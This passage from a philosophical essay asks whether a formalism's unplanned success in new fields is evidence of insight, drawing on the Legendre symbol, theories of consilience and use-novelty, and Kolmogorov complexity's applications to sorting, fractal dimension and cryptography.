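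Artin's law implies that the symmetry assigned to p depends only on the remainder when p is divided by 5, which is what quadratic reciprocity implies for the prime 5. The same holds, with a suitably generalised notion of remainder, for every such system whose symmetries commute. Reciprocity laws for cubes and higher powers are also special cases of Artin's law.

It is not very surprising that some version of the Legendre symbol turned up in Artin's theory. Mathematicians were looking for a law that had quadratic reciprocity as a special case, so something in it had to play the symbol's role. Tappenden concedes that one can always invent generalisations of a function, and that most will be uninteresting. The generalisations of the Legendre symbol were interesting because they connected subjects that had seemed to have little in common, such as the division of a circle into equal parts, complex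 analysis and elliptic functions. Legendre also could not have designed the symbol with the symmetries in Artin's theory in mind, since no theory of them existed yet. So this is a case of unplanned fruitfulness, although the new uses grew out of the old problem and not an unrelated field.

Tappenden's argument will not convince someone who thinks that *every* distinction between natural and artificial concepts is a matter of convenience, in physics and biology as much as in mathematics. Tappenden sets that dispute aside and claims only that mathematics is no worse off than the sciences. The example does establish that a definition's form is a poor guide to its merits, since Legendre's definition and the definition of a blip are both lists of cases.

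### Similarity against fruitfulness

Legendre introduced his symbol from scratch, so its success in number theory raises no doubt about whether it has kept an earlier meaning. An explication can raise this doubt because it replaces a concept people already have. The philosopher P. F. Strawson and other critics of Carnap objected that an exact concept is bound to misrepresent an inexact one, and so changes the subject.

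Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, think the deeper conflict is between similarity and fruitfulness. A formal concept has to be close enough to the everyday one to be about the same thing. But it is worth having only if it reveals something the everyday concept did not, which requires some mismatch. They call this the *paradox of adequate formalization*. It descends from the older paradox of analysis, in which an analysis that means exactly the same as the original is uninformative, and one that means something different is incorrect. Carnap avoided the older paradox by requiring similarity instead of sameness.

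Logic is a good example of a subject that narrowed as it became more exact. Dutilh Novaes and Reck start with the debates in Plato's Academy, where people argued by analogy and example as well as by deduction. Aristotle then defined a deductive argument as one whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, which excluded analogies and examples. The formal system in his *Prior Analytics* covers still fewer arguments, only those with two premises and sentences of four forms, such as "All A is B".

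Moving away from ordinary judgment can also bring large gains. Dutilh Novaes and Reck cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of studies that compared expert predictions with simple formulas. In a typical study, counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after 45-minute interviews, with access to school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The formula and the counsellors were predicting the same grades, so there is no worry that the formula changed the subject. Philosophers who replace the everyday concept of knowledge or of an argument have no such outcome to check against.

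Dutilh Novaes and Reck mention a milder reading, suggested by a referee, on which Carnap's criteria merely trade off against each other. They prefer to keep the word "paradox" because similarity remains essential. The milder reading seems better in light of another of Tappenden's examples, the definition of a prime number. At school, a prime is a number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. One can also define it as a number greater than 1 that divides a product only if it divides at least one of the factors. By this definition, 4 is not prime, because it divides 2 × 6 but neither 2 nor 6.

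The two definitions pick out the same primes among whole numbers, but not among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There, 6 equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and 2 divides this product without dividing either factor, even though 2 has only trivial factors. The most important facts about primes depend on the definition in terms of products, so number theorists now use "prime" for that property and "irreducible" for the school one.

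The product definition therefore agreed with the old concept on all the old cases and was still more fruitful. The zoologists' new concept of fish, however, excluded whales, which ordinary speakers had called fish. Fruitful concepts thus differ in how closely they match the old ones, and success in a new field does not show how close the match is. Finding out requires comparing the new concept with the old uses, as Frege did when he checked that his numbers behaved like the ones people count with.

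## Why unplanned success might be evidence of insight

Boole's algebra turned out to describe relay circuits, and Legendre's symbol turned out to be a small case of a theory that nobody had thought of in Legendre's lifetime. People who see such successes as evidence of insight seldom spell out why. The reasoning seems to be roughly this:

1. The makers of a formalism can tune it, adjusting the definitions until it solves the problem they have in mind.
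2. They cannot tune it to problems they did not consider.
3. So if it solves one of those problems, something other than tuning must explain the success.
4. The likeliest explanation is that the formalism captures a structure that the old and new problems share.

If all four claims hold, unplanned success is evidence of conceptual insight. Philosophers have debated closely related reasoning for almost two centuries, but applied to theories and facts rather than formalisms and problems.

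### From consilience to use-novelty

William Whewell, a British philosopher and historian of science, argued in 1840 that the best evidence for a hypothesis comes when it explains facts of a different kind from those it was made for. He called this the *consilience of inductions*. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, drew support from the way the moon and planets disturb one another's motions. The same force accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow shift in the direction of the earth's axis, which had seemed unrelated to those disturbances. Whewell thought this gave the theory a stamp of truth "beyond the power of ingenuity to counterfeit".

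Whewell compared consilience to two people who decipher different coded messages and independently arrive at the same key. He thought it guaranteed truth, and he knew of no consilient hypothesis that had proved false. But Coko (2023) points out in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* that Whewell's own favourite examples, Newtonian gravity and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true. Coko suspects that Whewell's confidence came from theology. If God built the world according to certain ideas and planted the same ideas in human minds, a mistaken idea would be unlikely to fit two separate classes of facts. Without that theological assumption, consilience is at most evidence that a hypothesis is true.

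John Stuart Mill denied that unplanned success was special evidence. An inscription might have a double meaning, so a wrong reading that fits the visible letters could also fit the hidden ones.

Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, used novelty to distinguish good repairs of a theory from excuses. A series of theories is progressive if each version predicts some "novel, hitherto unexpected fact" and some of these predictions come true. Someone who has seen one white swan and concludes that all swans are white makes no progress by finding a second. Simplifying yet another relay circuit with Boole's algebra is not progress either, because the result is not novel.

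A theory can impress people by explaining a fact they already knew, so the word "unexpected" is misleading when it suggests that timing is what matters. Astronomers, for example, knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit before Einstein explained it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a theory if it was not part of the problem situation that governed the theory's construction. His example used a slightly different idea, that Einstein had not *used* Mercury's orbit. Philosophers now call a fact *use-novel* if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if it was one of the problems the theorist hoped to solve.

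John Worrall, who developed the idea alongside Zahar, later shifted the emphasis from whether the theorist used a fact to whether the theory *needed* it. The wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the claim about the wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. But if the theory, using that wavelength, also predicts the right pattern for a single slit, that success supports the wave theory itself.

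The difference between unplanned and use-novel success matters for formalisms too. Suppose the makers of a formalism mention a hoped-for application in their first paper but never consult it when choosing their definitions. Success in that application would be planned, but it would still be a fair test because the makers never tuned the definitions to it.

### The case against novelty

The best case against giving novelty any weight is that evidence supports a hypothesis because of how the two are related, not because of which came first. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the peculiar virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and these reasons make it better supported than one made to fit the data. Without such reasons, a hypothesis gains no support from having been proposed first.

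Data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them, though some philosophers have claimed that they give it no support at all. Colin Howson refuted that claim with an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. If someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and gets 300 black ones, the obvious conclusion is that about 30% of the tickets are black. That hypothesis comes straight from the data, and the data support it very well.

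Dellsén, in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that "it was built to fit" and "it is correct" are compatible explanations. Tuning may explain why a formalism solves its first problem without showing that it missed the real structure. Dellsén even sees an advantage in facts that a hypothesis was built to fit, because nobody is likely to have faked them to suit the hypothesis. The worry about faked data applies to borrowed formalisms, because enthusiasts in the new field have a motive to find whatever data the imported equations require.

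Most defenders of novelty now accept much of this and say only that successful prediction is a symptom of some other merit. Patrick Maher imagined 100 tosses of a coin. One person watches the first 99 and then predicts that the last will be heads. Another predicts all 100 in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both make the same claim about the last toss, but the second person is much more believable, because the chance of 99 lucky guesses is 1 in 2⁹⁹ and it is far likelier that this person has some method.

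Marc Lange then changed the example so that the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Now the two people are about equally believable, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange thinks the successful calls mattered in Maher's version only because they suggested that something tied an apparently random list together. Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also argues that Maher found no scientifically significant way in which the order in time matters.

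I think this is the right way to deflate novelty, but it leaves novelty with a job.

 

A record of successes is a useful sign that a set of definitions is coherent when people cannot see this directly, but it adds little when they can. The 99 correct calls were useful in the same way. Douglas and Magnus observe in *State of the field* that scientists never have the perfect knowledge that would make such signs unnecessary.

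### How well the premises hold up

Makers can tune a formalism only as far as it has parts they can adjust. Statisticians can measure this for models with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Hirotugu Akaike's score for a model is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version, minus the number of parameters. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober use this score to explain when building a theory to fit the data is dangerous. They see nothing wrong with measuring a desk at 150 centimetres and concluding that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Nobody has a comparable score for definitions, so how much room the makers had to adjust them remains a matter of opinion.

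Almost by definition, the people who make a formalism cannot tune it to problems they did not consider, but other people can. Anyone who applies it in a new field may change the definitions until they work there, in which case the later user has done the tuning. The new problem may also resemble the old one so closely that fitting one means fitting the other. Mario Alai therefore asks that a novel fact be improbable beforehand and different in kind from the facts used to build the theory. The Legendre symbol meets this standard only moderately well, because mathematicians were looking for a law that included the old one.

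Roger White and others have noted that we need to explain how people came to choose a theory that fits. Nothing about the people who made the theory affects whether its theorems hold in a new field, because that is a matter of logic once the definitions are in place. White compares a theorist to an archer. If we know that the archer did not paint the target around the arrow, a hit is evidence of good aim.

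When a concept helps solve a problem its makers could not have foreseen, their skill in fitting it to the original problem explains this success only if the two problems share a structure. The success is therefore better evidence that the problems share a structure than that the makers understood it, since they may have captured it by luck.

Whether a shared structure is the most likely explanation of an unplanned success depends on the alternatives. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz describe Schindler's related proposal that predictions give a theory extra support only when they show that it has correctly identified a coherence of facts. This is another reason to ask which theorem led to the success in the new field.

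### Counting the attempts

Bayesian reasoning makes the argument more precise. The strength of evidence is the ratio between its probability if one hypothesis is true and its probability if the other is. Suppose that each serious attempt to use a formalism in a new field has an independent chance of success, which is 0.2 if the formalism is insightful and 0.02 if it is merely clever. These figures are made up.

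| What people know | Chance if insightful | Chance if merely clever | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which succeeded | 0.2 | 0.02 | Insight, 10 to 1 |
| 50 attempts, at least one success | 1.00 | 0.64 | Insight, 1.6 to 1 |
| 50 attempts, exactly one success | 0.00018 | 0.37 | Cleverness, about 2,100 to 1 |
| 50 attempts, exactly ten successes | 0.14 | 0.00000005 | Insight, about 3 million to 1 |

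A merely clever formalism tried 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64, chance of succeeding at least once. Learning only that a formalism tried many times has worked somewhere is therefore almost no evidence of insight, and learning that it worked once and failed 49 times is strong evidence against insight. With these figures, each success multiplies the odds of insight by 10 and each failure multiplies them by about 0.82, so eleven failures nearly cancel one success.

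Unplanned successes are weaker evidence of insight when a formalism is famous, because more people have tried to apply it to new problems. An old formalism has also had more time to attract such attempts. An obscure formalism that solved the first problem anyone tried it on outside its original purpose may have the better record, even if it has far fewer successes.

The strength of this evidence also has to be weighed against how rare insight is. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 formalisms are insightful, and that people try each one once. About 10 of the insightful formalisms will succeed, along with about 19 of the other 950. Only about a third of the successes then come from insight, even though each success is 10-to-1 evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Magnus and Craig Callender made a similar objection in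 2004. They argued that inferring a theory's truth from its success commits a base-rate fallacy unless one knows how often scientists propose true theories.

Lax standards for success weaken this evidence further. If one failed attempt in twenty is counted as a success, the chances in the first row of the table rise to 0.24 and 0.069, and their ratio falls from 10 to about 3.5. Fredrickson and Losada's use of the Lorenz equations, for example, was mistaken for a success for years.

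A formalism's failure on a problem counts against it only if competent people had some reason to think it would work there. If a field plainly violates the formalism's assumptions, nobody should expect the theorems to hold. People also try the most promising problems first, so a run of later failures may only mean that the good problems have run out.

### Rival explanations

A formalism may succeed in a new field because it is so general that it fits anything. In Bayesian terms, its chance of success is high whether or not the problems share an interesting structure, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Karl Popper made a similar complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history, which he thought people could adjust to explain any conceivable event.

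This objection is weaker against a demanding formalism such as Boole's algebra. Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if a false hypothesis would probably fail it, and relay circuits were a fairly severe test of the algebra. The case is stronger if the theorems fail in neighbouring fields, since this shows that the formalism does not fit everything.

Able people can also make a poor tool work. Whewell himself attributed success in discovery mainly to the "native ingenuity and sagacity" of the discoverer. If a brilliant mathematician solves a biological problem with a favourite formalism, another might have worked equally well.

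Whewell also supplied a good way to check, by seeing how much people had to add to a theory to explain new facts. The particle theory of light explained reflection and refraction. To explain the colours of thin films, its supporters gave the particles alternating "fits" in which they passed through a surface or bounced off it. They then added "sides" to explain polarisation, and special forces to explain why some crystals split a ray in two. Whewell thought these parts held together only while the theorist forced them to. The wave theory needed one new assumption for polarisation, that the vibrations run across the ray, and this assumption also gave the law for the crystals.

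If a formalism needs a fresh assumption for each new problem, its users probably deserve most of the credit for its success. Their talent is a weaker explanation when the original theorems are enough to solve the new problems and people of ordinary ability can repeat the solutions. Talent may still explain why somebody noticed the connection, but not why the theorems hold.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that people remember only the successes. Whewell remarked that people soon forget the guesses they have rejected. Kepler was unusual in writing his down. Researchers who spend a few months failing to apply a formalism to a new problem rarely publish the failure, so we usually don't know how many attempts were made. We need that number to judge how strongly the successes count as evidence of insight.

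Mayo discusses a study with a similar problem. It compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment to school. It found several high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to appear by chance. A reader who saw only those correlations couldn't know this, and a list of a formalism's successes has the same defect.

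We can sometimes estimate how many failed attempts have been forgotten. With the made-up figures, a merely clever formalism would need about 500 serious attempts to produce ten successes, and that much work by competent people tends to leave traces in abandoned research programmes, critical reviews and the memories of those involved. If a search finds only a few dozen attempts, forgotten failures are a poor explanation for ten successes. They remain a good explanation for a single success, unless there is a record of how many people had tried before.

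## Kolmogorov complexity as a proof technique

Kolmogorov complexity is a good test of this argument because people have tried it on many problems and published some cases where older methods did better. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written C(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

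C(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Combining a Python program that outputs x with a Python interpreter written in Fortran gives a Fortran program that outputs x. The interpreter has a fixed length of c bits, so the Fortran version of C(x) exceeds the Python version by at most c for every x. A Fortran interpreter written in Python gives a similar bound in the other direction. Since c may be many thousands of bits, C(x) means little for short strings, and the theorems about it concern long ones.

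A string is *incompressible* if no program shorter than the string outputs it. Every length n has at least one such string, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 programs with fewer than n bits, and each program outputs at most one string. The same count shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A proof can rely on an incompressible string without identifying one, which matters because only finitely many particular strings can be proved incompressible.

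Three people arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff wanted a general method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to measure the information in an individual object, whereas Shannon's entropy is an average over a random source. Gregory Chaitin wanted to know how long a program must be to compute a given finite sequence and what makes such a sequence random.

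Li and Vitányi (1995), in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, write that "none of the inventors" had in mind lower-bound proofs, which show that a computation must take at least a certain number of steps. Li and Vitányi wrote the standard textbook on the subject, so they are hardly neutral, but their claim fits the three aims, which all concern the length of programs, not their running time.

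### The incompressibility method

The first people to apply Kolmogorov complexity to running times used it to prove results that others already had. Their approach became a general recipe:

1. Take an incompressible object, or a nearly incompressible one. It might be a string, a number or an ordering of a list.
2. Suppose that the claim fails for this object.
3. Use the failure to describe the object in fewer bits than its complexity.
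4. This is a contradiction, so the claim holds for the object. Since most objects are nearly incompressible, it also holds for most of them, and usually on average.

For example, the recipe gives a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose there are only k of them. Every positive whole number n is then a product of powers of these k primes, so the k exponents are enough to recover n. If n has m binary digits, it is less than 2ᵐ, so each exponent is less than m and fits into ⌈log m⌉ bits, which means log m rounded up. (Logarithms here are to base 2.) A fixed program of c bits, which includes the list of primes, can read the exponents and multiply everything out. Therefore

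C(n) ≤ k⌈log m⌉ + c.

But there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ numbers with exactly m binary digits, and only 2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1 programs with fewer than m − 1 bits. At least one of these numbers therefore has a complexity of m − 1 or more, so m − 1 ≤ k⌈log m⌉ + c. This inequality has to hold for every m, but it fails for large m because k and c are fixed and m grows much faster than log m. For example, if there were only four primes, a number with a million binary digits would need at most 80 + c bits.

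Li and Vitányi apply the same idea to finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states. No such machine can accept exactly the strings made of k zeros followed by k ones. If a machine could, its state after reading k zeros would identify k, because one could start it in that state, feed it ones, and count them until it first accepted. A state takes a fixed number of bits to write down, so every k would have a description of bounded length, which is impossible because there are infinitely many values of k.

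Li and Vitányi extend this into a test that exactly characterises the languages that finite automata can recognise. The usual textbook tool, a pumping lemma, cannot rule out some languages that no finite automaton recognises. The older Myhill–Nerode theorem, which they use in their proof, already gave an exact test, but they find their own easier to use for showing that finite automata cannot recognise a language.

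### Heapsort and Shellsort

The method is especially useful for finding an algorithm's average running time. The usual approach follows a whole distribution of inputs through the computation, which can be very hard. *Analysis of Sorting Algorithms by Kolmogorov Complexity (A Survey)* (Vitányi, 2009) gives an argument by Ian Munro that follows a single incompressible input instead.

Munro's argument is about Heapsort, which sorts n items. Heapsort first arranges them in a *heap*, a binary tree in which no item is larger than the one above it, so the largest is at the top. The tree has about log n levels. In each round, the algorithm removes the top item, takes another item from the bottom, and moves it down from the top to a new place.

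J. W. J. Williams's original heapsort makes two comparisons per level as an item moves down the heap, one to find the larger of the two items below and one to check whether the moving item should stop. Robert Floyd's version skips the second comparison, goes all the way to the bottom, and then climbs back up until the item fits. If the item belongs δ levels above the bottom, Williams's version makes about 2(log n − δ) comparisons and Floyd's makes about log n + δ, so Floyd's is better if δ is usually small. This seems likely, but it is hard to prove directly because every round changes the distribution of possible heaps.

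Munro's proof avoids these distributions:

1. There are n! possible orderings of the input, and log n! is about n log n − 1.44n. Most orderings therefore have a complexity of at least n log n − 2n, even for a program that knows n. Take one of these.
2. Record how the items move while the algorithm builds the heap. The record takes at most about 3.2n bits, and anyone who has it and the heap can work backwards to the original ordering. The heap must therefore have a complexity of at least n log n − 6n, with some room to spare.
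3. In each later round, record the moving item's path from the top as a series of left and right turns. Together, these paths are enough to run the sorting backwards from the finished list to the heap, so they must take up at least n log n − 6n bits.
4. A path that stops δ levels above the bottom takes log n − δ bits, plus about 2 log δ bits to indicate its length. The values of δ − 2 log δ can therefore add up to no more than about 6n over all the rounds. So the average δ stays below some constant, however large n is.

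It follows that Williams's version makes about 2n log n comparisons on average and Floyd's about n log n, with errors proportional to n. For a million items, these leading terms are about 40 million and 20 million. Other researchers had also analyzed Heapsort precisely, but Munro's analysis is remarkably simple.

Shellsort is a better test, because here the method gave a new result. Shellsort sorts a list in p passes. In each pass it separately sorts the groups of items that are a certain distance apart, and in the last pass that distance is 1. For about four decades, nobody had a general, nontrivial lower bound on its average running time. Then Tao Jiang, Li and Vitányi used incompressibility to prove that, for every choice of distances, the average number of comparisons is at least proportional to

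p · n^(1 + 1/p).

A rough calculation shows where this formula comes from. In each pass, each item moves past some number of larger items. These np counts are enough to reconstruct the original ordering, which takes about n log n bits to describe. That is an average of about (log n)/p bits per count, so a typical count is about n^(1/p), and the total is about np · n^(1/p), which gives the formula.

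The bound is exact up to a constant factor for one pass. For two passes the bound is n^1.5, but Donald Knuth had already shown that the best choice of distances takes time proportional to n^(5/3). The bound also implies that Shellsort can average n log n comparisons only if the number of passes is proportional to log n. Vitányi left open whether any choice of distances achieves that average.

### Could other methods have done it?

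Vitányi grants that mathematicians could obtain all these results by other means, since anything provable follows from the axioms of mathematics. He reports that this has happened in practice with the Shellsort argument, which later turned out to work as a counting argument.

Something similar happened with a geometric problem named after Hans Heilbronn. In *The Average-Case Area of Heilbronn-Type Triangles*, Jiang, Li and Vitányi showed that if n points are scattered at random in a square with sides of length 1, the smallest triangle with three of them as corners has an expected area proportional to 1/n³. Part of their proof is that two corners of a tiny triangle confine the third to a narrow strip, so the third takes unusually few bits to describe. In 1999, after a preliminary version of the paper appeared, John Tromp proved the main result by the probabilistic method, which works with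 the probability that a random object has a given property.

The proof that there are infinitely many primes shows why such translations work. If there were only k primes, there would be at most mᵏ lists of exponents for the 2ᵐ⁻¹ numbers with m binary digits, which is too few once m is large. This version doesn't mention programs. Munro's proof also uses one fixed procedure for recovering the ordering, so one could count that procedure's short inputs instead. The most original part of the definition is that it allows for every possible program at once, but this contributes little to these proofs. They are good evidence that it helps to think in terms of description length, but only weak evidence for the rest of Kolmogorov's idea.

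Kolmogorov complexity is dispensable in principle, but that isn't much of a criticism, since any definition that meets Frege's requirements is dispensable in the same way. It is more useful to ask whether people would have found the proofs without it. The history of Shellsort suggests that sometimes they would not have, at least not for a long time. Counting arguments were available throughout those four decades, but nobody found the one that works until there was an incompressibility proof to translate.

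A method that only guides the search can therefore add a lot, but its successes partly reflect the skill of the people searching. Li and Vitányi wrote many of these papers. Jiang and colleagues also say that no other method seems to work in some cases, but this is weak evidence, since their own triangle result was soon proved by another method.

The method has also given weaker results than older ones. In *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method*, Jiang, Li and Vitányi used it to estimate the expected length of the longest sequence that appears in both of two random n-bit strings, in order but possibly with gaps. They put this length between about 0.667n and 0.867n, but earlier and more intricate arguments had already put it between 0.762n and 0.838n.

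In the second part of that work, Buhrman, Jiang and colleagues studied the average number of comparisons needed to find which bit is more common in an n-bit string. The answer was already known to be 2n/3 minus a term proportional to √n, with a very small error. Their short incompressibility proofs gave 2n/3 with an error of order √(n log n), which is too large to show the √n term. In both cases, the method gave a decent first approximation with little effort, but the older methods were more precise.

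### Fractal geometry

A later application to geometry relies much more on the idea that an individual object contains a definite amount of information. It concerns *Hausdorff dimension*, which measures how much room a set takes up at fine scales. A line has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2, but an intricate set can have a dimension in between. To calculate a set's dimension, one covers it with small pieces of diameters d₁, d₂, … and takes the sum d₁ˢ + d₂ˢ + …. The dimension is the value of s above which one can make this sum as small as one likes.

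This definition gives every single point dimension 0, so it seems that nothing about individual points could reveal the dimension of the whole set. Jack Lutz and Neil Lutz found a way around this. For a point x, let K_r(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a point with rational coordinates within 2⁻ʳ of x. (K is a variant of C in which no program is the beginning of another. The two differ by at most a logarithmic amount.) Their *point-to-set principle* is that for any set E,

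dim_H(E) = min_A sup_{x∈E} lim inf_{r→∞} K_r^A(x) / r.

The ratio K_r/r is the number of bits of program needed per bit of precision, and the lim inf is the lowest value the ratio keeps returning to as r grows. A is an *oracle*, an infinite list of yes-or-no answers that a program can look up. The dimension of the set is therefore the information density of its most complex points, given the most helpful oracle.

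Dinowitz (2026), in *Point-to-set principles in dynamical systems*, illustrates the principle with the Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after repeatedly removing the middle third of every remaining interval. Its points have base-3 expansions that use only the digits 0 and 2. The first k digits locate a point to within 3⁻ᵏ, which is about 1.585k bits of precision, but they take at most about k bits to describe because each digit has only two possible values. The ratio of description length to precision is therefore at most about 1/1.585, or 0.63, and for any oracle, a point whose digits are random relative to it reaches this value. The dimension is therefore log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63.

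As with Heapsort, one suitably complex object can stand in for all the others. To prove that a set has dimension at least s, it is enough to find, for each oracle, points in the set whose information density is arbitrarily close to s.

The principle has led to new theorems about problems geometers already cared about. One is about the distances from a single point of a set to its other points. Cholak, Csörnyei and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic information bounds for distances and orthogonal projections*, considered sets in the plane of dimension s ≤ 1 that satisfy a mild regularity condition. They proved that for some choice of point, these distances form a set whose dimension is at least 3s/4 or arbitrarily close to it. When s is 1/2, this bound is 0.375, while the best earlier bounds were about 0.286.

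In rough outline, if we know two points and their distances from an unknown point x, then x lies on two circles, which usually cross in only two places. The two distances therefore contain nearly all the information in x, so at least one must contain about half of it or more. This argument fails if one distance is simple to describe at some levels of precision and the other at different levels. Cholak and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing x with a similar point for which both distances are simple at the same level.

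*Improved bounds for radial projections in the plane* (Csörnyei and Stull, 2025) studies how many directions a set occupies when seen from a point of another set. It obtains the best known lower bound by combining a new inequality about the complexity of a line with a theorem from ordinary geometry by Kevin Ren and Hong Wang. *The information content of points on lines and k-plane extensions* (2025) uses the technique of Cholak and colleagues to limit how much the dimension of a set can grow when one extends pieces of planes into whole planes.

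These theorems face the same objection as the sorting proofs, and the history of projections is a good example. John Marstrand proved that a well-behaved set in the plane has a projection of the largest possible dimension in almost every direction. Neil Lutz and Donald Stull used Kolmogorov complexity to extend this to some less well-behaved sets, and Tuomas Orponen then found a combinatorial proof that also covered higher dimensions. Stull went back to Kolmogorov complexity to cover a wider class of sets in the plane, and Fiedler and Jing (2026), in *Projections of sets with optimal oracles onto k-planes*, did the same in higher dimensions. They acknowledge that for well-behaved sets, there are sharper estimates of how many directions are exceptions.

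Miyabe (2026), in *Ball codes*, goes further and gives a classical proof of the point-to-set principle itself. A ball code is a codebook that names small balls in space with strings of bits. Miyabe shows that the Hausdorff dimension of a set is the number of bits per unit of precision needed to name balls around its hardest points, using the best codebook for that set. This statement involves no computer and no oracle. The point-to-set principle follows by storing the codebook in an oracle.

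This result shows that the connection between dimension and description length doesn't depend on computation. That makes it more convincing as a shared structure, and also means that Kolmogorov's definition isn't the only way to establish it. But Miyabe notes that the classical proof doesn't replace the other tools people use with the principle. An important one is *symmetry of information*, the theorem that the information in two objects together equals the information in the first plus whatever the second adds, up to a small error.

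Hausdorff dimension is decades older than Kolmogorov complexity but played no part in its design, so the usefulness of Kolmogorov complexity there was unplanned. Dinowitz's extension of the principle to the entropy of dynamical systems is closer to the original purpose, since Kolmogorov saw his measure as another way to formulate entropy.

### One-way functions

Cryptography uses functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, because nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Such *one-way functions* exist if and only if many basic tools of cryptography do, including private-key encryption and digital signatures. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

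*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) connected this question to a version of Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. No algorithm can compute C(x) for every string, but Kᵗ(x) can be computed by running every short program for the allotted time. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is *mildly hard on average*, meaning that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm fails to compute Kᵗ on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings when n is large enough. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit of at least (1 + ε)n steps, where ε is a positive constant.

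For one direction, Liu and Pass construct a function that takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result. Reversing this function on (ℓ, z) means finding a program of length ℓ that outputs z. Anyone who could usually do so could compute Kᵗ(z) by finding the smallest ℓ that works. Liu and Pass also have to show that this succeeds on random strings, not only on the strings that random programs tend to output. The old counting argument helps here, because every n-bit string has a program not much longer than itself, so a random program outputs it with a probability not far below 2⁻ⁿ.

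For the other direction, Liu and Pass start from a *pseudorandom generator*, which turns a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. One can build such a generator from any one-way function. Its outputs have short programs, consisting of the generator and the seed, while truly random strings almost never do. An algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly could therefore tell the two apart. But an algorithm that is right only about most strings might be wrong about all the generator's outputs, because these are rare. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator that loses very little of the seed's randomness, so its outputs are common enough that the algorithm can't be wrong about nearly all of them.

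A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that Kolmogorov complexity is older than modern cryptography, which began in the 1970s. Researchers in the Soviet Union were already studying the time-limited version in the 1960s, as a candidate for a problem that requires brute-force search. They also considered whether an algorithm could solve it for most strings. The time limit and the question of average difficulty were therefore not introduced to suit cryptography.

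The theorem leaves open whether cryptography could rest on *worst-case* hardness, the weaker assumption that every efficient algorithm fails on at least some strings. In 2025, Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when a particular "boundary" problem, telling random strings from nearly random ones, is hard in the worst case. The first version of this result either needed strong assumptions or used a nonstandard definition of complexity.

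Later that year, Liu and Pass's *One-way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* removed the strong assumptions for a more standard definition, in which programs can use random bits. For ordinary Kᵗ, the proof still needs a standard assumption that implies efficient algorithms can do without randomness. Liu and Pass would prefer to use the simpler problem of telling random strings from structured ones. If the worst-case hardness of that problem were enough to give one-way functions, and the problem were also NP-complete (one of the hardest in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check), then one-way functions would exist as long as some problem in NP has no efficient randomised algorithm. Cryptographers have wanted such a result since 1976.

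*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether one could do without Kolmogorov complexity. The paper studies the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that includes all of NP. Shuichi Hirahara had proved that if all of these problems are easy on average, then algorithms can solve every instance in time 2^O(n/log n), slightly faster than brute force. The theorem doesn't mention Kolmogorov complexity, but all the known proofs use it. Researchers would like the stronger conclusion that every instance is easy.

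Goldberg and colleagues show that this stronger theorem is equivalent to a statement about time-limited Kolmogorov complexity. Roughly, the statement is that an efficient way to estimate this complexity with a generous allowance for extra running time yields an efficient way to estimate it with a small allowance. Any proof of the stronger theorem would therefore also prove this statement.

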